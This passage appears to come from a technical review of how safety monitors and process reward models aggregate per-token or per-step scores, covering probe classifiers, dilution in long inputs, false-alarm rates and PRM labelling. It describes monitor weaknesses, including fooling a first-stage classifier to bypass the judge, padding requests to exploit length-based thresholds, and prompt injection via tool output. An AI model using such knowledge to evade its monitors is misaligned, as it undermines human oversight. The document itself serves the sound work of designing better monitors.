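where f is the share of harmless inputs that the first stage passes on. In the two-stage system of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10 percent of traffic. The total was therefore about 43 percent of the cost of running the second classifier on everything, and most of it came from the first stage. A probe costs almost nothing, so with 5.5 percent of traffic passed on, the total falls to about 6 percent.

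The combination can be more accurate than the judge alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues often saw a slight improvement when the first stage used a low threshold. They think the two stages make different mistakes, so the first removes more of the judge's false alarms than of its correct detections. McKenzie and colleagues instead send the judge the conversations whose probe scores are closest to the median.

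The first stage also limits what the system can catch. If it sends 95 percent of harmful inputs to the judge and the judge catches 90 percent of those, the system catches 85.5 percent. Even a perfect judge would raise that only to 95 percent. An attacker who can get the first stage to confidently classify a harmful prompt as harmless bypasses the judge. In the tests of the two-stage exchange classifiers, no attack from the paid testing programme got detailed answers to all the forbidden questions. But experts working outside the programme did find such attacks, using automated tools and substantial effort.

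Faults between parts, such as contradictions, need a different kind of selection. A text of 200 sentences has 19,900 sentence pairs, too many for an expensive judge to compare routinely. Li and colleagues' checker first extracts passages likely to be involved in a contradiction, then compares them in pairs and quotes the evidence. Thirty extracted passages would make only 435 pairs.

This checker found 55 percent of the 1,000 contradictions planted in 200 stories, and 88 percent of its reports were correct. Two professional novelists found 17 percent, but they earned one dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days, so this is a weak measure of what careful human readers can do. The checker cannot find a contradiction if its first step leaves out either of the conflicting passages, which is a particular risk when both look ordinary by themselves.

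## Does length hide rare harm or multiply false alarms?

A longer output dilutes rare harm under averaging and gives a worst-case rule more chances to raise a false alarm. A simple statistical model shows how large the two effects are.

### Rare strong signals and widespread weak ones

Suppose a text has n units and harmless scores are independent random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In a harmful text, k of the units have their scores raised by m. The mean then rises by km/n, while its own noise has a standard deviation of 1/√n. Measured in standard deviations, the mean's signal is

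km / √n

When local scores are aggregated by their maximum, a harmful unit stands out only if its score exceeds the highest noise score, which grows like √(2 ln n) for n units, where ln is the natural logarithm. The highest noise score is about 3.0 for 100 units, 4.3 for 10,000 and 5.3 for a million.

If 20 scattered units in a harmful text of 10,000 units are raised by 3, the mean's signal is 20 × 3 / 100 = 0.6, which is too small to distinguish from noise. The highest of the 20 typically reaches about 4.9, only a little above the ceiling. If the same 20 units are adjacent, a 20-unit window has a signal of 3 × √20 = 13.4. If instead every unit in the text is raised by 0.1, the mean's signal is 10, but the maximum rises by only 0.1, about a third of its normal variation between texts.

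If each rule has a threshold that flags 1 percent of harmless texts, it catches approximately these shares of the harmful ones:

| Harmful text | Mean | Maximum | Best window of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 scattered units raised by 3 | 4% | 56% | 2% |
| 20 adjacent units raised by 3 | 4% | 56% | almost 100% |
| All 10,000 units raised by 0.1 | almost 100% | 2% | 7% |

Each rule fails badly on at least one text. The third text resembles the conversations in which McKenzie and colleagues found that averaging performed best, because the evidence in those conversations was spread throughout.

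### Between the mean and the maximum

Statisticians call the first kind of signal *sparse* and the third *dense*. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, studied how strong a sparse signal must be before any test can find it. They wrote the share of raised units as n^(−β) and the size of the rise as √(2r ln n), so a larger β means a rarer signal and a larger r a stronger one. As n grows, reliable detection is possible only if r exceeds

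β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4

(1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1

Over the whole range, the maximum works only if r exceeds the second expression. It is therefore as good as any test for the rarest signals, but worse than the best test when β is below 3/4. For 10,000 units, β = 3/4 corresponds to 10 raised units and β = 1/2 to 100. So at that length, the maximum is roughly as good as any test up to 10 harmful units, a plain sum becomes useful from about 100, and neither is best in between.

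The test that Donoho and Jin recommend for this middle range is *higher criticism*, which they trace to the statistician John Tukey. In Tukey's story, a young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5 percent level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Higher criticism makes this comparison at many significance levels α and keeps the largest standardised excess:

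HC = max over α of √n · (share of units significant at α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

A monitor could apply this by counting how many units exceed each of several score levels and comparing the counts with those for harmless text. In the example with 20 scattered units, harmless texts average 0.3 scores above 4, and harmful texts average 3.5. Flagging any text with at least three such scores would catch about 70 percent of the harmful texts and flag 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. Using the maximum score instead would catch about 42 percent at the same false alarm rate. This also supports using the top-k mean, which rises when several units score high, wherever they occur.

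These limits describe what happens as n becomes very large, and they can be misleading at realistic lengths. By the formula, the maximum should start to detect 20 raised units among 10,000 at a rise of about 1.8. At that rise, with a 1 percent false alarm rate, it would catch fewer than 5 percent of such texts.

Harmful units are much easier to find when they are adjacent. With a window of 20, a rise of about 1 catches half the harmful texts, whereas the maximum needs about 2.9. Few developers know the length of a harmful passage in advance, and trying every window length could produce more false alarms. Walther (2021), in *Calibrating the scan statistic with size-dependent critical values*, reviews work showing that correcting for this can make detection only slightly harder. A text of n units contains only about n/w separate windows of width w, so the noise ceiling for that width is about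 √(2 ln(n/w)). For 10,000 units, it falls from 4.3 for single units to 3.5 for windows of 20 and 2.1 for windows of 1,000. A threshold high enough for single units is therefore needlessly strict for wide windows, so a detector can lower it as the window widens.

In *Calibrating the scan statistic*, Walther and Perry (2020) found by simulation that a scan over all window lengths needs a threshold of 4.71 for 10,000 units, above the 4.3 that the formula gives. For 1,000 units, the plain scan needs 4.14, but an early version of the adjusted scan needed 5.09 for a single-unit signal, which made it much worse than the plain scan at finding the shortest signals. Their own versions avoid most of this loss but are slightly less sensitive at the widest windows.

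Averaging can also work here if it averages likelihood ratios instead of the scores themselves. A window's likelihood ratio is how much more likely the scores are if that window contains a signal than if there is none. Chan and Walther (2011), in *Detection with the scan and the average likelihood ratio*, showed that the plain scan is optimal only for the shortest signals. Averaging the ratios over all windows is optimal for longer signals and only slightly worse for the shortest. Harmless windows don't dilute this average much, because the ratio for a strongly harmful window can be millions of times larger than the rest.

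### How false alarms add up

If a scorer wrongly flags each harmless unit with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of n harmless units is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a scorer wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless units and its errors are independent, a harmless text of 1,000 units has a 63 percent chance of at least one false alarm. To keep that chance at 1 percent, the scorer could wrongly flag only about one unit in 100,000.

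Correlation between errors usually makes this less severe. Suppose the 1,000 units are tokens in sentences of 20, and the scorer's errors always affect a whole sentence. There are then only 50 separate chances of an error, and the false alarm rate is 4.9 percent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the limits when nothing is known about how the errors are related. The rate for the text is at least p and at most np, capped at 1. Here that range is 0.1 to 100 percent, so a false alarm rate measured on single units barely constrains the rate for long texts.

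The false alarm rate also depends on what counts as the "whole text." An AI agent may make several attempts at one task, and its monitor can raise a false alarm on each one. If the false alarm rate is 5 percent per attempt, a task with ten independent attempts has a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

### Length-specific thresholds

The maximum score from noise alone rises with text length, and a developer can offset this by using a higher threshold for longer texts. In the noise model, the threshold for the maximum rises slowly, but a harmful unit of fixed strength still becomes harder to catch. The last two columns below assume one harmful unit whose score is raised by 5, with a fixed threshold of 4.75 for comparison.

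| Units in text | Threshold for 1% false alarms | Harmful texts caught at that threshold | False alarms at a fixed 4.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.72 | 90% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 4.75 | 60% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.61 | 27% | 64% |

Length-specific thresholds reduce false alarms on long texts but miss more of the harm in them. They still help, because a fixed threshold is too high for short texts and too low for long ones. They also give attackers a reason to pad a request with harmless text, since a longer text needs a higher score to be flagged.

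Setting a separate threshold for each length band requires separate data for each band. Gao calculates the minimum number of independent harmless examples needed to certify, with 95 percent confidence, that a threshold keeps the false alarm rate below a target. The minimum is 59 for a target of 5 percent, and the same formula gives 299 for 1 percent and 2,995 for 0.1 percent. Ten length bands at 1 percent each would need almost 3,000 harmless texts, including 299 in the longest band, where examples are usually scarcest. Meeting these minimums makes it possible to certify a threshold but doesn't ensure that the threshold detects any harmful text.

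The guarantee also fails if the calibration texts differ from those in use. In Gao's test on agents that had read malicious instructions planted in a tool's output, thresholds meant to allow 10 percent false alarms produced between 18.7 and 20 percent.

Another option, which needs less data, is to calibrate a single threshold on complete outputs. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) count a harmless output as a false alarm if any of its steps crosses the threshold, then choose the most sensitive threshold that keeps the share of such outputs below a target. This accounts for the lengths in the calibration data without requiring enough examples of each length to calibrate it separately. In tests on maths solutions and harmful conversations, the method controlled false alarms and raised correct alarms earlier than one that models the scores separately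 at each step, although the latter sometimes caught more failures.

However, the guarantee applies to the mix of lengths as a whole, so long outputs can have far more false alarms than the target if short ones have fewer. The researchers also note that their threshold doesn't account for any drift in scores as the output goes on.

### Dilution in guard models

Whole-text judges also miss more harm as texts grow, and dilution explains much of the loss. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) placed short labelled passages in harmless Wikipedia text and tested 15 guard models, counting strict and lenient settings separately. As the texts grew from about 250 to 32,000 words, the average share of harmful texts the models caught fell from 76 to 25 percent, while the share of safe texts they passed hardly changed.

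The researchers also filled texts of the same lengths with copies of the harmful passage, to separate the effect of dilution from that of length. Detection then fell only from 85 to 68 percent, so most of the original loss came from the harmless text around the passage. Consistent with this, attention from the final position to the harmful passage in six of the models was three to five times lower in the longest texts than in the shortest.

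Their simplest remedy is a worst-case rule: split the text into chunks, have the guard model judge each one separately, and flag the text if any chunk is judged harmful. At 32,000 words, 256-word chunks raised the six models' average F1 score, which combines missed harm and false alarms, from 40 to 78 percent. Chunking slightly lowered the score at 250 words, where there was little dilution to correct. Choosing a different chunk size for each length improved on the best single setting by only about half a point, averaged over five tests.

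The result is strong evidence of dilution but weaker evidence that the worst-case rule is safe to deploy. Before building the main test, the researchers removed any filler passage that a set of guard models had flagged, so the remaining filler was unusually unlikely to cause false alarms. Harmful texts also made up more than half of the main test set, whereas they are very rare in ordinary traffic. A text of 32,000 words has about 128 chunks of 256 words, and if a guard model wrongly flagged 1 percent of chunks independently, the worst-case rule would flag 72 percent of harmless texts of that length. Chunking also improved F1 by 12 to 24 points when the filler was real conversations, source code or Chinese text, but F1 on a test with many harmful examples is a poor guide to whether false alarms would be rare enough in deployment.

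### The Gemini study: from short training texts to a million tokens

In their Gemini study, Kramár and colleagues measure both effects on very long inputs. They trained probes to detect cyberattack requests from activations in a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training set had 3,175 prompts: 1,928 short attacks (under 10,000 tokens each), 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks.

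The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens and went up to 1,040,000. The researchers made the harmless ones by adding related code from public repositories to ordinary coding requests. For the attacks, they put a harmful request before the code, after it or just before the last repository. They chose thresholds without using long prompts, by minimising an error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. They trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on validation data.

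One of their new designs is called *MultiMax*. A small neural network first transforms the activations at each token j into a list of numbers yⱼ. Each of the probe's H heads then scores every token with its own learned vector vₕ and keeps only the highest score:

verdict = Σ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ), summed over heads h = 1 to H

An attention probe instead takes a weighted average of the token scores for each head. MultiMax can also replace that average at test time in a probe trained with attention weights. The results below include both versions, and the last column combines errors on all nine test sets, short and long.

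| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Weighted error, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of token scores | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Trained with attention, tested with MultiMax | 0.0% | 44.0% | 21.93% |
| Trained and tested with MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
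| Rolling windows (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Rolling windows, tested with MultiMax | 1.7% | 1.9% | 2.50% |
| Design found by AlphaEvolve | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The mean missed nearly every long attack, as the model predicts. If a request has 200 tokens that each score three standard deviations too high, its signal in a prompt of 900,000 tokens is 200 × 3 / √900,000, or about 0.6. Taking the highest moving average removed almost all these misses but raised false alarms from 0.5 to 13.6 percent. Both probes had the same learned weights, so the change comes entirely from aggregation.

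The hard maximum did even worse when the probe had been trained with attention. Training with the maximum instead lowered the false-alarm rate on long prompts from 44 to 7.8 percent, which suggests that a scorer has to learn to avoid the isolated high scores that a maximum picks out. But a version with 20 heads, also trained with the maximum, flagged 82 percent of the long harmless prompts.

Rolling windows were a good compromise. The selected probe missed 3.0 percent of long attacks and had a false alarm rate of 1.2 percent, even though it was trained only on short prompts. The miss rates are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks, so 3.0 percent would be about seven misses and 1.7 percent about four. Such differences are too small to be the basis for choosing between the better designs.

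A learned rule can fail because of its training data. The attention probe missed 87.9 percent of long attacks when it was trained on short prompts. When its training data included long prompts, it missed 1.3 percent and had a lower weighted error than any other probe. The short-trained probe missed attacks but raised no false alarms on long inputs, although the paper says at one point that softmax weighting triggers too often on them.

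Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much, and the researchers had to build a special system to load the activations in parts because they didn't fit in the accelerators' memory. Windows therefore made training much less expensive, with a small and uncertain loss of accuracy. When test texts resembled the training texts, the rolling-window probe was no more accurate than the ordinary attention probe. On a collection of public datasets, its median AUROC was 0.979, compared with 0.983 for the ordinary probe.

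The weights also affect which design looks best. An earlier version of the study weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic 50 times as heavily as missed attacks. With those weights, a rolling-window probe had an error of 0.88 percent and the short-trained attention probe 0.94 percent, although the rolling-window probe missed 10 percent of long attacks and the attention probe missed 92 percent. The researchers changed the weights because the earlier ones led to extremely high miss rates.

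Because the thresholds came from shorter prompts, the study tests how well each rule carries over to new lengths. A rule might do better with a threshold set on long prompts. For example, a higher threshold would reduce the moving average's false alarms, but the published results don't show how many more attacks it would miss. The mean would benefit less from a new threshold because its signal is so small.

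The results also suggest that the scorer's errors cluster. The moving-average probe flagged 1.0 percent of short harmless prompts. If errors in separate stretches were independent, a prompt 90 times as long would have a false alarm rate of 60 percent, even if the short prompts had averaged 10,000 tokens. The actual rate was 13.6 percent. For the selected window probe, the same calculation gives 47 percent, but the actual rate was 1.2 percent. Some of the gap may arise because repository code differs from users' requests, but assuming independence clearly overstates the false alarm rate here.

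### A moving average that beat the mean

In Anthropic's 2025 study of classifiers that need little compute, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues made the same change to a probe for requests about biological weapons. They trained the probe on the mean of the activations for about 70,000 synthetic prompts. At test time, they either kept the mean or took the highest moving average of the token scores. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 disguised questions and 2,500 prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier system's safeguards.

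With the mean, the probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier, which used 0.6 percent as much computation as the guarded model. With the moving average, it did better than both that classifier and the next larger one. The researchers attribute the difference to dilution in long inputs. This explanation is likely, but it is untested because they did not report results by length.

In the Gemini study, the same switch increased the overall error. The studies differ in topic, prompt length, test data and how they measured success. Anthropic's researchers used log-space AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold set in advance. Kramár and colleagues fixed a threshold and then applied it to much longer prompts. A moving average can rank prompts well and still raise too many false alarms when the threshold was set on shorter ones.

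### Measuring concentration and clustering

To choose between averaging and worst-case aggregation, a developer can use the monitor's data to measure how concentrated the harm is and how the scorer's errors cluster.

To measure how concentrated the harm is, people would mark every harmful passage in a sample of real harmful outputs. The developer would then count the harmful units, check whether they are adjacent and measure how far their scores rise above those of harmless units. To catch 90 percent of harmful texts with 1 percent false alarms, the harmful units must raise the mean score by about 3.6 of its standard deviations. In the noise model, that takes 120 units, each raised by 3, in a text of 10,000 units. If real harmful texts usually have far fewer harmful units, averaging will miss most of those texts. The choice between a window and a top-k rule then depends on how close together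 the harmful units are.

These numbers can't come from the Gemini and LongGuard tests, because the researchers chose how concentrated the harm was when they planted short harmful passages in long harmless texts. Real misuse may be more spread out, for instance if an attacker discusses one plan throughout a long conversation.

For clustering, the developer would run the scorer on harmless texts of several lengths and record how often at least one unit crosses the threshold. If p is the false alarm rate per unit and F the rate per text, the text behaves as if it had this many independent units:

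ln(1 − F) / ln(1 − p)

If the false alarm rate is 0.1 percent per token (p) and 5 percent per text of 1,000 tokens (F), each text has the equivalent of about 51 independent chances of error, or one for every 20 tokens. If that ratio holds at greater lengths, F will reach about 40 percent at 10,000 tokens. Averaging scores over a window several times longer than the clusters of errors would cancel out many of them, provided that harmful passages are at least as long as the window.

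If F instead levels off as texts get longer, the errors probably come from particular kinds of documents, such as the *Plague Inc.* conversations in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. The developer then needs a better scorer, because a length-specific threshold would do little to reduce these errors.

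## Can a later step repair an earlier error? Evidence from reward models for reasoning

A model can correct a reasoning mistake a few steps later, whereas a dangerous passage stays dangerous whatever follows it. Whether a corrected mistake should still lower the overall score depends on what the step scores mean, which varies with how developers train the process reward model (PRM).

Suppose a PRM gives the three steps of a solution scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The product is 0.315, the minimum is 0.5 and the last score is 0.9. Each of these can be the right overall score, depending on what it is used for.

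### What a step score can mean

If each score is the chance that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, multiplying the scores gives the chance that the whole argument is valid, here 31.5 percent. The third step's high score can't make up for doubts about the first.

A score can also estimate the chance of reaching the right final answer from this point, which researchers call a *value*. Half of all continuations from step 1 would then succeed, 70 percent of those from step 2 and 90 percent of those from step 3. Each value already reflects everything written so far, so the newest one replaces the others. If the same model keeps writing, the values satisfy

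vᵢ = the average of vᵢ₊₁ over all the next steps the model might write

For example, half of the possible second steps might have a value of 0.7 and the other half 0.3, which average to 0.5. Once the model has written one of the better steps, the 0.5 is out of date. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.7 would count the same risk twice.

The minimum fails in a different way, because it can give the same score to candidates that end very differently. In best-of-N, all candidates answer the same question, and on a hard question they may all start with a low value. If one candidate has values of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.95 and another has 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4, the minimum is 0.3 for both. Selecting by the last score would pick the first candidate.

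Developers estimate values from simulated continuations, as the Math-Shepherd team did. That team used *hard labels*, which are 1 if any attempt reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. A *soft label* is the share of attempts that do. With eight attempts that each succeed with probability v, the average hard label is

1 − (1 − v)⁸

This is 0.94 for v = 0.3 and still 0.34 for v = 0.05. A PRM trained on hard labels therefore mostly indicates whether success is still possible. A low score means that success is close to impossible, so taking the minimum makes more sense for hard labels than for soft ones.

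Both kinds of label also depend on which model finishes the solutions. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) had two models finish the same 1,000 solutions. The resulting hard labels agreed on only 79 percent of steps, and agreement fell as solutions got longer.

### Conflicting results from 2024

Lightman and colleagues, who used human labels, found little difference between the product and the minimum of the step scores, and the Math-Shepherd team used the minimum. Three papers from 2024 then recommended different rules.

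Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, trained a process reward model (PRM) on soft labels from 16 attempts per step. In best-of-N selection, ranking solutions by the last step's score worked better than ranking them by the minimum or product of the step scores, which they attributed to the soft labels. Using only the last score makes a PRM act like an *outcome reward model*, which scores only complete solutions, but their PRM still outperformed an outcome reward model built from the same language model. Labels on intermediate steps therefore seem to improve the scorer even when the aggregation rule uses only the last score.

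Snell and colleagues also trained a model to revise its own answers. Its accuracy rose with successive revisions, but revision also turned about 38 percent of correct answers into wrong ones. Later text can therefore introduce errors as well as repair them, and the last score is reliable only if the scorer detects the new errors. To address this, the researchers used a verifier or a majority vote to choose among all the answers in a sequence.

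Working independently of the Math-Shepherd team, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained PRMs on soft labels and compared ten rules for combining step scores on maths and Python problems (*Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*). Rules that emphasise high scores did best, including the maximum and the average of the odds, p/(1 − p). For scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the odds are 1, 2.3 and 9, so the highest score contributes almost three quarters of the total. The minimum and the product did worse than an outcome reward model.

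Their explanation is that the model completing the partial solutions often fails even when the partial solution is good. A low label may therefore reflect the model's weakness, while a high label shows that the answer could be reached from that step. Labels for early steps were the noisiest because the model still had the most left to write, and including those steps could make the verdict worse.

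They also trained PRMs on both kinds of label for three language models and tested them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Labels and rule | Llemma | Llemma with extra maths training | Mistral with extra maths training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, maximum | 54.7 | 72.4 | 80.3 |
| Soft, minimum | 51.2 | 70.1 | 77.8 |
| Hard, maximum | 50.2 | 68.9 | 78.1 |
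| Hard, minimum | 52.4 | 70.8 | 79.2 |

For all three models, taking the maximum works best with soft labels and taking the minimum works best with hard labels. This is the clearest evidence that the aggregation rule should depend on what the scores mean, although the differences are only one to four points and solutions to these problems average fewer than five steps.

The maximum is still a risky choice, since a solution can look promising at step 3 and fail at step 4. Wang and colleagues think the maximum worked for them because their PRM was less confident about early steps, so these rarely had the highest score. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* found that the maximum performed poorly, so its success probably depends on early steps rarely scoring highest.

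*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used the minimum for best-of-N but the product for *weighted voting*, where each solution votes for its final answer with a weight equal to its overall score. Voting depends on the size of these scores as well as their order. Suppose three solutions with answer X each have step scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and one solution with answer Y has 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9. With the minimum, X wins by 1.5 to 0.8. With the product, Y wins by 0.58 to 0.38, because multiplying the step scores reduces the weight of the doubtful solutions much more.

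Sun and colleagues also found that training a PRM to judge final answers as well as steps helped when people had labelled the steps. It didn't help significantly with the simulated Math-Shepherd labels, probably because these already come from final answers. A label for step 3 based on simulated continuations contains information about whether step 8 will succeed, which a human label for step 3 does not.

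### The Qwen team's comparison

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, by Alibaba's Qwen team, tests whether the best aggregation rule depends on how the training steps were labelled. It compares PRMs trained on human labels, a language model's judgements and simulated continuations. The paper reports that, for PRMs trained on simulated continuations, the last step's score did significantly better than the product or the minimum of the step scores. It reports the opposite for the other two kinds of label.

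The paper's detailed results support this only in part. Each PRM chose among eight solutions per question, written by either a small language model (7 billion parameters) or a large one (72 billion). The table shows average percent accuracy over seven maths and science tests.

| PRM and source of its labels | Small: last | Small: product | Small: minimum | Large: last | Large: product | Large: minimum |
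|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd (continuations) | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 68.0 |
| RLHFlow Mistral (continuations) | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.4 | 66.6 | 69.4 | 67.5 |
| RLHFlow Deepseek (continuations) | 63.1 | 64.9 | 63.5 | 67.5 | 69.3 | 67.8 |
| Qwen on Math-Shepherd data (continuations) | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 69.3 | 69.5 | 69.4 |
| Qwen on PRM800K (people) | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 | 68.6 | 69.4 | 69.2 |
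| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (continuations and a model judge) | 66.1 | 67.6 | 67.1 | 69.5 | 69.9 | 69.7 |

For the PRM with human labels, taking the last score is the worst rule with both generators, as the theory predicts. For the four PRMs trained only on continuations, however, it ranks first in just one of eight comparisons, and also in one of eight on three Chinese test sets.

Hard labels may explain much of this. The Math-Shepherd data uses them, and the RLHFlow models follow the same training method. We would expect the minimum to do well for such PRMs, given the results of Wang and colleagues. The idea that we should use the last score whenever labels come from simulated continuations is therefore too broad, and the best evidence for it comes from soft labels.

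One of the seven tests, MMLU STEM, also has a large influence on the results. With the small generator, the last score did worse than the product on this test by 1.3 to 5.5 points for the four continuation-trained PRMs. On the other six tests combined, the last score beat both other rules for three of these four PRMs, though for one of the three the lead was less than 0.1 points.

The minimum and the last score are also often identical. For four publicly available PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's, the final step had the lowest score in more than 40 percent of solutions. The Qwen team takes this as a sign that these PRMs have come to score the final answer more than the reasoning.

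Improving the scorer made more difference than changing the aggregation rule. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was trained on solutions where simulated continuations and a model judge gave the same location for the error. With the small generator, it scored 66.1 percent under its worst rule, which was higher than any other PRM of similar size scored under its best rule. A majority vote among the eight final answers, which uses no scorer, scored 66.2 percent and beat most of the PRMs.

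### Solutions that correct themselves

Labelling often stops at the first mistake, because later steps may depend on it. This is reasonable for short solutions, but newer reasoning models write long chains in which they abandon failed approaches and correct errors.

Yang and colleagues tested three PRMs on two sets of solutions that all reach the right answer. In one set every step is correct, and in the other the model makes a mistake and then corrects it. They measured how often each PRM classified the solutions as correct.

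| PRM | No errors | Corrected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Math-Shepherd | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.93 | 0.59 |

Math-Shepherd had the largest drop, although its labels are meant to tolerate mistakes that a model can recover from. Labels defined this way evidently aren't enough if the PRM's training data contains few chains that go wrong and recover. When a solution's score is the minimum of its step scores, a PRM that correctly gives the mistaken step a low score will also reject the whole solution, so these drops don't show that the PRMs misjudge individual steps.

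To fix this, the researchers also label the steps after a mistake, using two rules. Under *error propagation*, a step is wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake without correcting it or starting a new approach. Under *error cessation*, a step is correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new approach that contains no error.

Suppose a six-step solution goes wrong at step 3, builds on the mistake at step 4, corrects it at step 5 and finishes correctly at step 6. The table compares three ways of labelling the solution, assuming that at least one simulated continuation from each step succeeds.

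| Labelling method | Labels for steps 1 to 6 | Minimum | Mean | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything after the first error is wrong | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Propagation and cessation | 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Hard labels from continuations | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Relabelling changes the mean and the last score, but the minimum is still 0 because step 3 is wrong. Yang and colleagues used the last score in best-of-N, so their results don't show that a strict rule can accept corrected mistakes. With hard labels, this solution passes under the minimum, but only because those labels count the two faulty steps as good.

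A strict rule could accept the solution if it took the minimum only over the steps that support the final answer, here steps 1, 2, 5 and 6. This would require information about which steps depend on which. A simpler version would ignore every step before the latest correction, but it would then also ignore earlier mistakes that the correction didn't fix.

The researchers used OpenAI's o1 model to label the training data. Human checkers accepted 96.3 percent of its step judgements, compared with 66.8 percent for GPT-4o. With 64 candidates per question, the resulting PRM solved 81.6 percent of 500 competition maths problems, and the next best PRM solved 77.8 percent. Its F1 score for identifying correct and incorrect steps was also higher, at 0.83 compared with 0.77 for the next best.

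Labels beyond the first error probably explain only part of this gain. When the researchers trained on the same solutions but stopped at the first error, accuracy on the 500 problems was 0.2 to 2.2 points lower, depending on the number of candidates. When they added solutions until both versions had the same number of labelled steps, the version that stopped at the first error matched or beat the full method with 16 or more candidates. On the harder AIME 2024 contest, the full method still solved one or two more of the 30 problems. The full method's main proven benefit is getting more training labels from each solution.

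### Where the mean and the minimum nearly tie

Whether to use an average or a worst-case rule depends partly on the property being measured. Xia and colleagues take the minimum for validity, but their evaluator also scores redundancy, which suits an average better because it is a matter of degree. *Grounding the Score* uses the geometric mean, which is 0.68 for scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, slightly below the ordinary mean of 0.7.

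Fu and colleagues compared averages with worst-case rules on much longer texts in *Deep Think with Confidence*. They used the model's own confidence instead of a PRM. For each token, they took the k tokens that the model considered most likely at that position and computed

C = −(log P₁ + log P₂ + … + log Pₖ) / k

The value is high when one token is far more likely than the rest, because the logarithms of the small probabilities are large negative numbers. With k = 5, one probability of 0.96 and four of 0.01 give a value of 3.7, while five probabilities of 0.2 give 1.6.

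To avoid dilution, they also scored each trace by its lowest-confidence window of 2,048 tokens and by the average confidence of its lowest tenth of windows. For each question, they took a vote over the answers from 512 traces, weighting each answer by its trace's confidence. In some runs, they counted only the most confident tenth of traces. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, over 23 combinations of model and test. Unweighted voting scored 83.0.

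| Confidence measure | All traces vote | Most confident tenth votes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the whole trace | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| Lowest window | 83.0 | 84.4 |
| Lowest tenth of windows | 83.0 | 84.0 |
| First tenth of the tokens | 83.0 | 81.9 |
| Last tenth of the tokens | 83.1 | 84.6 |

The choice of measure makes almost no difference when every trace votes, probably because the weights are too similar to change many results. With filtering, using the lowest window is half a point better than using the mean.

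The paper's main results make the gap look much bigger because they compare an unfiltered mean with filtered versions of the other measures. For DeepSeek-8B on the HMMT 2025 maths contest, the unfiltered mean gets 69.9 percent, compared with 79.5 for the filtered lowest tenth of windows and 83.9 for the filtered last 2,048 tokens. With the same filter, the mean reaches 84.3 percent.

Even the half-point gap comes from a single combination, GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT, where filtering by the mean gives 80.3 percent and filtering by the lowest window gives 92.0. Without that combination, both measures average 84.1 percent. Across all 23 combinations, the lowest window does better in 11, the mean does better in 10, and they tie in two. The HMMT test has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. Fu and colleagues repeated each experiment 64 times, but with new samples of traces for the same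 problems, so the repetitions don't show how the rules would do on other problems.

Window length mattered about as much as the choice between the two rules. With filtering, the lowest-window rule scored 83.5 percent with 512-token windows, 84.0 with 1,024 and 84.4 with 2,048. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), the measure that uses the lowest tenth of windows first became worse at distinguishing correct traces from incorrect ones as the windows grew, then improved. Even at its best, it did worse than the paper's own method, NeuralConf, did with the longest section from the end of the trace.

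Low confidence is also an ambiguous sign of error. Fu and colleagues associate it with repeated words such as "wait" and "think again", which they say disrupt the reasoning and lead to mistakes. But the same words often introduce a correction, so a lowest-window rule can give a trace a low score because of the passage that corrected its error. The end of the trace instead shows how confident the model was afterwards. This may be why the last tenth of the tokens did slightly better than the lowest window, though the 0.2-point difference is too small to confirm this.

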